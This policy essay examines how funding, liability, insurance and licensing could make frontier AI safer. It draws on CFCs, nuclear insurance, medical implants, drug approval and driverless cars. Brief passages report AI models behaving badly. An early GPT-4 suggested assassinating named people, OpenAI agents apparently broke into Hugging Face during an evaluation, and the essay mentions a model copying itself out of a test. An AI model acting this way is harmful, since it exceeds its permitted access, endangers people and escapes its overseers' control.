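In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly easy because pumps and other cheap alternatives already existed.

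In the late 1970s, manufacturers began looking for chemicals to replace the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they gave up around 1981, according to Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and new regulation looked unlikely, so nobody would have had a reason to buy the substitutes.

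British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the effort. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

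DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over populated regions, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It had less to lose than its earlier resistance suggested, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue and it could expect to sell the replacements.

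Dugoua measured the treaty's effect on research by tracking 14 possible substitutes in US patents and scientific articles and comparing them with industrial air pollutants that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. By this comparison, the treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which weights the pollutants to match the substitutes more closely, gives increases of 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

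Patents for the substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had supported the treaty because they already had the substitutes, as some commentators have argued, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed it. Consumer pressure is also unlikely to explain the increase, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances.

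Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid for research on CFC substitutes. The Montreal Protocol's binding limit on CFCs apparently led companies to develop substitutes by assuring them that they would have customers. Their progress made stricter limits easier to accept, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the treaty's 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. CFC production and use fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty.

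One group of replacements, the HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Another, the HFCs, did not, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut their use too. Each new chemical needed a fresh evaluation, much as Nielsen recommends.

Making AI safe will probably be harder than replacing CFCs was. Chemists knew that a good substitute had to have a structure similar to a CFC's, and they had known many of the candidates for decades. They could also measure how much ozone each one would destroy. AI developers have no comparable list of designs known to be as capable as today's models but safer, and no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. DuPont could also give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while a frontier AI company earns most of its money from AI.

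### Grants, prizes and purchases

Funders can pay for work in advance, reward a result or become customers.

| Support | What the funder pays for | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research, whether or not it succeeds | Nobody can define success in advance | The funder has to pick the right team |
| Prize | The first result that passes a test | The goal is clear but the best method is not | Teams need money before they win, and may aim only to pass the test |
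| Advance purchase commitment | A future product that meets a set standard | Companies could make the product but doubt that anyone will buy it | The funder must choose a standard and price years ahead |
| Public procurement | A product that the government will use | Early versions work but cost too much for other buyers | The product may suit the government better than everyone else |

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of success. A grant would cost the funder $10 million. A prize would have to be at least $50 million to attract a company, but the funder would pay it only one time in five, so its expected cost is also $10 million. The important difference is that a prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the developer. A company that knows its own chances well may be better placed to take that risk, while a small research group may be unable to.

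Prizes can attract a lot of outside money. Teams spent roughly $100 million in total competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, which went to the builders of a private crewed spacecraft in 2004. Judges could easily tell whether a spacecraft had reached space, but a prize for detecting deception in AI models would be much harder to judge, because a method could pass every test the organisers thought of and still fail on a more capable model.

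In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Companies had already done most of the research, so the commitment mainly encouraged them to build factories. Government purchases helped computer chips at an earlier stage of development. The US government bought all the integrated circuits produced in 1962, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33, and other customers bought most of the circuits.

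AI safety probably needs several kinds of funding at once. Grants suit basic research on why models misbehave. A government that already uses AI could promise to buy monitoring tools that meet a published standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.

### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to AI safety, security and training new researchers rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

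Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to align AI with human interests. Resolution announced the grant in July. According to Pirate Wires (2026), the grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

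Other funders appear to be much smaller. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one research group, alongside Coefficient Giving. An industry-backed fund has given more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

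Public money is harder to total because it comes through many separate programmes. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) later set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams whose work includes mathematical proofs that software will behave as intended. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023.

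These sums are small compared with the industry's spending. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 billion on compute and infrastructure every nine or ten days. But Coefficient Giving reports that its main constraint is staff time. It now requires fewer approvals for each grant, and it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first discussing it.

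Funding projects quickly is useful if powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but it leaves less time for independent evaluation. Coefficient Giving also funds some of the groups that investigate and measure AI companies, so its mistakes could affect much of the field. More independent funders would help, since a good project needs only one of them to see its value. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project can go ahead because one actor wrongly judges it to be good.

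### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety research makes AI more useful, which gives companies a reason to build and sell more of it. For example, safety researchers helped develop a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. This method later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises public funders to choose work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, so a grant for it may only replace money they would have spent anyway. The paper also suggests sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. That would slow the spread of new capabilities, but fewer people could check the findings or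 use them to make other models safer.

An AI model that follows a user's wishes more closely is not always safer. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who pretended to be an anti-AI radical, to whom the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names. OpenAI never suggested it would release this version.

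Partial progress on safety can also make a company launch a product it would otherwise have held back. The company in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose, and its product would earn it $2 billion and bring society $20 billion, but might cause a $1,000 billion disaster. The company will launch if the chance of disaster is below 4 percent, because its expected loss is then less than $2 billion. Society gains on average only if the chance is below 2 percent. If safety research cuts the chance from 10 percent to 3 percent, the company launches and society loses $10 billion on average.

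Guest and colleagues call this range a "dangerous valley". They recommend that funders keep supporting safety research, since further progress would bring the risk below 2 percent, and combine it with rules that let a regulator block a launch while the risk is still too high for society.

### Defences that help attackers, and defences that break

An AI model that finds security holes can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on this and other safety problems. The company suspects that skills such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems mainly help defenders, while writing exploits and avoiding detection mainly help attackers. It wants researchers to find out whether training can improve the first group without improving the second much. If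 the skills prove hard to separate, defenders may need access to the model early enough to make repairs before everyone else gets it.

A protective technology can also fail at its main job. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or software update is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that an AI model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a 128-bit strength, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

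HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had to replace it because it was not yet in use. Paying people to attack a defence before it is widely used can therefore be as worthwhile as paying for its invention, particularly now that AI has made some attacks cheap to find.

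A second defence is a useful backup if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two schemes each have a 20 percent chance of breaking, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both break is 4 percent. If they depend on the same mathematical assumption, the chance of both breaking could be as high as 20 percent. The United States had already approved other quantum-resistant signature standards in 2024, including one that relies on quite different mathematics from HAWK.

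## Making developers bear the cost of rare disasters

Public funding makes safer technology cheaper to build. Governments can also make dangerous technology more expensive, so that a company treats harm to other people as its own cost. Liability makes the company pay its victims after an accident. Compulsory insurance makes it pay premiums in advance, and the insurer pays the victims if there is an accident. A bond is a deposit that the company loses if it causes harm. A tax charges the company for the risk it creates, whether or not an accident happens.

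### When the damage is more than the company owns

A company is judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the consequences. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on making it safe.

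Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company, which cares only about its average profit, never buys insurance if its assets are worth less than the damage it might cause.

The liability rule makes some difference to whether a company delays a launch to make it safer. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The company in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose, and can earn $2 billion by launching now at a 1 percent risk of disaster or $1.5 billion by launching a year later at 0.2 percent. Under strict liability, it would wait only if it had more than $62.5 billion to lose. Under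 negligence, if courts treat the year of safety work as reasonable care, a company that waits owes nothing after a disaster. Waiting is then worth the full $1.5 billion, so the company would wait if it had more than $50 billion to lose.

Negligence has its own weakness, because a careful company will launch a product even if it does more harm than good. If the year of safety work cut the risk of a $1,000 billion disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent, the company would still launch, even though society would lose $20 billion on average from the remaining risk and the product is worth only $18 billion.

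### How much cover to require

Compulsory insurance gets round the company's limited wealth by collecting money before the disaster. Suppose the law makes the company liable for damage up to a limit, C, and requires insurance for all of it. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the company's gain in billions of dollars is

launch now: 2 − 0.01C

launch a year later: 1.5 − 0.002C

| Required cover ($ billion) | Gain from launching now ($ billion) | Gain from launching later ($ billion) | What the company does |
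|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Launches now |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Launches later |
| 500 | −3.0 | 0.5 | Launches later |
| 1,000 | −8.0 | −0.5 | Abandons the product |

The thresholds are the same as when the company's own wealth was at stake. The company launches carefully above $62.5 billion and abandons the product above $750 billion. Full cover for the disaster would therefore end a useful project, because the company collects so little of the benefit. Any limit between the two thresholds leads to a careful launch, which is the right result, so a government could misjudge C badly and still do good.

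The range is this wide only because waiting costs the company so little. If rivals would take most of its customers during the delay, leaving it a profit of $0.3 billion, the company would not choose the careful launch under any limit. It would launch now if C were below $200 billion and give up if C were higher. Insurance cannot replace an agreement among competitors when a delay would lose the company this many customers.

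The calculation also assumes that the company is risk-neutral and that the insurer bases the premium on the care the company actually takes. A company that had to bear the losses itself and feared ruin would probably wait at a lower limit. The second assumption matters more, because an insurer that cannot tell whether the company has done the safety work charges the same premium either way, and the company launches now to earn the extra $0.5 billion. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then make a company more careless, because an uninsured company would at least fear losing its own assets. An insurer can easily check that a power plant has a safety device, but it may struggle to judge how well the plant trains its operators.

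Real insurers also charge more than the expected payout, to cover their costs and the risk they take on. If they charged twice the expected payout, the company would switch to the careful launch at about $31 billion of cover and abandon the product at $375 billion.

Posting a bond gives a company the same incentive to take care as being liable for that amount, but the company has to put up the whole sum up front. Shavell makes a similar objection to requiring a minimum level of assets. Accidents at a chemical plant might have an expected cost of about $100,000, although the worst could cost several million. Requiring the plant's owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm. Bonds work better for moderate, predictable costs, such as cleaning up a mine when it closes.

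A tax works even if the company has few assets, because the company pays it before any disaster. A tax of one-tenth of the expected harm would cost the company $1 billion if it launched now and $0.2 billion if it launched later, the same as the premiums for $100 billion of cover. But a government would have to estimate the risk itself, without an insurer that could lose its own money if the estimate is too low.

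### The nuclear insurance pool

The Price-Anderson Act has governed insurance for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

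Together these payments provide up to $15.5 billion per accident, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme so that the government can bring in new reactors until the end of 2065.

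Price-Anderson has mainly helped victims get paid quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The act also requires reactor owners to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. No American accident has yet needed the shared pool.

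The limit is low compared with the damage from the worst accidents abroad. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, and the industry still considers the limit essential for building new reactors.

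The pool also gives each owner a weak reason to be careful. Owners pay an equal share for each reactor, so an owner whose only reactor caused a $15 billion accident would pay about 1 percent of that sum through the pool. Fear of losing an expensive reactor is probably a stronger motive.

A pool for frontier AI would have far fewer members. Five companies would have to promise $12.5 billion each to provide $62.5 billion. The company that caused a disaster would then pay only a fifth of the total, too little to make it wait in the earlier example. The pool would therefore have to charge careless members more, which would require someone to inspect them.

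### Why AI disasters are hard to insure

Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use in the same way. If the chance of a $10 billion loss is 0.1 percent a year, the expected payout is $10 million a year, and if the chance is 5 percent, it is $500 million. Ten years without a disaster would be compatible with either probability, and by then the insurer would be covering quite different technology.

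AI failures can also affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. Its expected payout is $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and all have the loss at the same time, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. It then has to keep far more money in reserve, although the expected payout is the same.

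Some insurers have responded by leaving AI out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers see a new market, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London began working through a company called Armilla to sell cover for losses from AI tools that malfunction, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information.

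These new insurance policies suit failures that are frequent enough to study and small enough to pay for. They do little about the kind of catastrophe that, as Anthropic warned its investors, no single insurer may be able to cover. A government could require as much cover as insurers can offer and raise the amount as insurers learn more, but at first the amount might be far too small to change a large developer's choice.

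### What liability did to medical implants

Liability can drive companies out of useful work even when they did nothing wrong. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money than Vitek. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, which brought them only a small part of their revenue.

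Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so patients' distrust of implants is less likely to explain the fall.

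In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

Liability does not usually have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one their own, in which higher liability was associated with more research or patenting on average. One explanation is that liability also rewards firms for inventing safer products. A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced launches of new medical devices in the same category but did not slow the firms' patenting.

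The implant case is a reason to be careful about who has to pay for AI disasters. Chip makers and cloud companies supply AI developers much as DuPont supplied implant makers, and they also have more money than many of their customers. They would be slower than DuPont was to stop supplying those customers, because AI is a much larger part of their business than implants were of DuPont's. But if they were liable for decisions they cannot control, they could still stop supplying small developers, whose business matters least to them.

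### Liability compared with taxes and bans

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares four ways a government could respond after a technology shows signs of harm. In the model, liability for actual harm does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. A research ban does worst because people keep using the existing harmful version and nobody can improve it.

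A simplified example shows why liability can work better than a tax. Technology A brings benefits of 20 a year and causes harm of 16, so it is worth 4. Technology B brings benefits of 10 and has a 50 percent chance of causing the same harm, so it is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. If the government taxes A by 16 but leaves B untaxed because nobody knows whether it is harmful, users gain 4 from A and 10 from B, so they choose B. If users instead expect to pay for any harm that occurs, they value A at 4 and B at 2, so they choose A.

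This argument weakens if users are judgment-proof. If they can pay no more than the 10 they earn from B, their expected payment falls from 8 to 5. B then seems worth 5 to them, so they choose it after all.

The ranking also depends on the harm being moderate. If the harm would exceed the benefits of even the improved technology, Gans finds a stronger case for bans. He also assumes that people learn about harm from using a technology and can change course afterwards. A disaster that kills millions of people would often violate both assumptions, so Gans's ranking is a better guide to ordinary harms from AI than to catastrophes.

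### AI liability law so far

American courts are already hearing cases with identifiable victims and damages that defendants can afford to pay. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her teenage son's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The estate of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

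Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law is enough to hold developers liable for a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution the company failed to take, and that existing law does not treat keeping a product off the market as such a precaution. He therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the release itself unreasonable, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that drug companies breach their duty by knowingly selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

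Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability doesn't account for the benefits AI brings to people other than its developer, which is why full cover ended a useful project in the earlier example. Releasing a model that finds security holes might help some attackers but help defenders more. A court applying a negligence standard could take that into account.

Lawmakers have sought both to expand and to limit developers' liability for harm caused by AI. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their cases, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026, though victims must still show that the product was defective. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an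 AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how their models work.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers strictly liable if a frontier AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that let others download its model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The proposal exempts universities, infrastructure providers and businesses that use the models, which should avoid a repeat of the implant suppliers' withdrawal.

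The proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. Its key provisions also don't require developers to carry insurance, so a developer could still cause far more damage than it could pay for.

Another objection is that every state might write different rules. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's concern that this would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Covering only the largest developers would reduce the burden on small ones, but only a national law could make the rules uniform.

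### Charging for near misses

Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts. Even if the courts survived, the damages could be far more than a developer could pay. In a scenario from an article in Noema, an AI system kills a million people. At more than $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the damages would exceed $10 trillion. Weil estimates that making several companies share the liability would increase the amount victims could recover less than tenfold.

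Weil's answer is to collect some of the money earlier. Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, which courts normally use to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would allow them after a smaller accident if the accident was related to a catastrophic risk that nobody could insure. The company would then pay for the disaster that might have happened as well as the harm that did. In simplified form,

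punitive damages = uncollectable loss from a disaster ÷ expected number of near misses per disaster

In the running example, victims of a $1,000 billion disaster could not collect $950 billion of their losses. Suppose there are 20 near misses for every disaster, so the early launch has a 20 percent chance of a near miss and the later launch a 4 percent chance. The formula gives punitive damages of $47.5 billion. That would charge the company for the whole danger, so it would abandon the product. A much smaller award, just over $625 million, would be enough to make it wait instead.

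The method depends on having enough near misses. With fewer than 19 for every disaster, the damages in this example would exceed the company's $50 billion. Weil concedes that the proposal would work poorly if company leaders expected near misses to be rare. It could also encourage companies to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a company might train a model to avoid a visible kind of misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the near miss would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would need a good technical understanding of both the near miss and the larger risk, which even AI researchers often lack.

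Courts would also have to abandon the requirement of malice or recklessness and base damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislators are more likely to make these changes, and they could announce the rules before the first accident. They could also require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that underrated the danger would have to convince an insurer to cover the model before training or releasing it.

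Ramakrishnan raises two problems that affect every kind of liability. First, a company may avoid looking for dangers, because evidence that it knew about a risk can increase the damages it must pay. This is especially harmful in AI, where developers have most of the expertise and information. Second, a company facing a ruinous judgment may take more risks. If it has $50 billion and expects to owe $60 billion, a reckless project with a small chance of earning $20 billion may look like its best hope of survival.

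Some changes to the law could reduce these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that skip a precaution that a similar developer takes. Directors could be made personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not employed independent evaluators. Directors can also be unable to pay the full damages, but the risk of losing their own homes and savings may influence them more than a threat to the company.

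Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, still wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, and rejects the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that it should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's strongest point is that liability makes companies count harm they would otherwise ignore, without a regulator having to choose every precaution. But that works only if a company expects that it will be able to pay and that somebody will be able to collect. For disasters that don't meet those conditions, Ramakrishnan argues more persuasively that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the danger beforehand, and give independent experts the power to check their work.

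## Setting conditions on development and release

A law that makes developers deal with a danger before they sell anything has to settle six things:

1. which activity needs permission
2. how large or dangerous the activity must be before the rule applies
3. what evidence the company has to produce
4. who judges the evidence
5. what happens if the company fails
6. how the authorities can withdraw permission later

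Governments have set conditions on the development and release of medicines since the 1930s and of driverless cars for more than a decade. The rules for frontier AI are much newer, and most require companies to disclose information rather than ask for permission.

### Which activity to cover

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961.

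When Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly told the applicant that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, and the drug did not go on sale. But the law barely regulated drugs that a company called experimental. The applicant had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and the drug harmed at least 17 American babies.

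Congress closed both gaps in 1962. Since then, a company has had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Congress also gave the FDA the power to stop trials on people.

A rule that covers only the sale of AI models would have a similar gap, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so during an evaluation. California's *SB 53* (2025) partly covers this stage. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it doesn't require them to get permission for that use.

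### Where to set the threshold

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. With thresholds like these, a company can tell in advance whether the rule applies to it, but the thresholds go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms at about 400 percent a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two.

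The threshold may already be too high. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ calculations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. It also weakens SB 53, because the law's reporting rules don't cover models below the threshold, even if their developer has built larger ones.

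A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Ball warns that as computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will eventually apply to small firms far behind the frontier. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU AI Act is more flexible. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list.

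OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

Ball would regulate companies rather than models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to tell one model from the next, but companies remain easy to identify. A rule for companies could also apply to their security, their research practices and the models they never sell. It would still need a way to cover a small company that builds something dangerous, a possibility the California Legislature acknowledged when it passed SB 53.

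### How much proof to ask for

Requiring stricter proof keeps out more bad products but delays good ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that American companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law.

That conclusion is probably too strong. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had not passed the American law. Many of the missing drugs may have been useless. When the FDA had older medicines re-examined, it found that 1,051 of 3,443 products did not work as their makers claimed.

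Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000. Delay had therefore done serious harm, and much of it came from a shortage of staff rather than from the standard of proof.

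However, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An agency with too few reviewers may rush its hardest cases to meet a deadline.

The right standard also depends on what patients lose by waiting. The FDA usually accepts about a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that it should accept a chance above 20 percent for drugs that treat advanced pancreatic cancer, because patients have so little time and so few alternatives. The same reasoning supports a much stricter standard for an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic, particularly if customers can keep using the previous model.

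California requires companies developing driverless vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles at each phase of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is enough to expose a very bad system but not to prove that a system is safe. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 1.5 million miles without a crash. Fatal crashes happen about once every 80 million miles, so the same test for them would take about 240 million miles without a fatal crash.

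The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. It can draw on simulations and engineering analysis as well as mileage, but recognizing a weak safety case takes expertise.

### Releasing a product in stages

California's permits also widen access step by step. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules still require, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

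Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a regulator might want this kind of control over AI. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group of users first. Harm to other people grows in proportion to the number of users. The chance that a test reveals anything useful is

chance of learning = (number of test users ÷ number needed for certainty)^α

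where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small tests are more informative. Suppose it takes a million users to be certain. If α is 0.5, a test on 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of producing useful information, and a test on 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. If α is 0.1, the smaller test already has a 63 percent chance.

A tax does not lead developers to test the right amount, because they may privately disagree with the regulator about the danger. Suppose the regulator sees a 1 percent chance of $100 billion of harm and the developer sees a 0.1 percent chance. If the developer must pay for any harm that occurs, the regulator calculates an expected payment of $1 billion, but the developer calculates only $100 million. The regulator could charge ten times the harm, but it cannot tell which developers already agree with its estimate, and those developers would then expect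 to pay $10 billion and might drop a good product.

Charging in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, does not solve the problem either, because how much testing a developer wants depends on the results it expects, and an optimistic developer expects good results.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator make two decisions. It first allows a full release or requires a limited test. After the test, it allows a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This gives the best result in their model without anyone having to know what the developer believes. Gans ranked taxes above bans, but he left out private disagreements of this kind.

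Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for this reason, releasing it only to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing.

Anthropic chose those organisations and could end the restriction when it wanted. A rival with a similar AI model was free to release it without any such restriction. The theoretical model also assumes that everyone sees the test results, but a company running its own trial can choose which findings to publish. A limited release would also do little to contain an AI model that could copy itself out of the test.

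### When the developer knows more than the regulator

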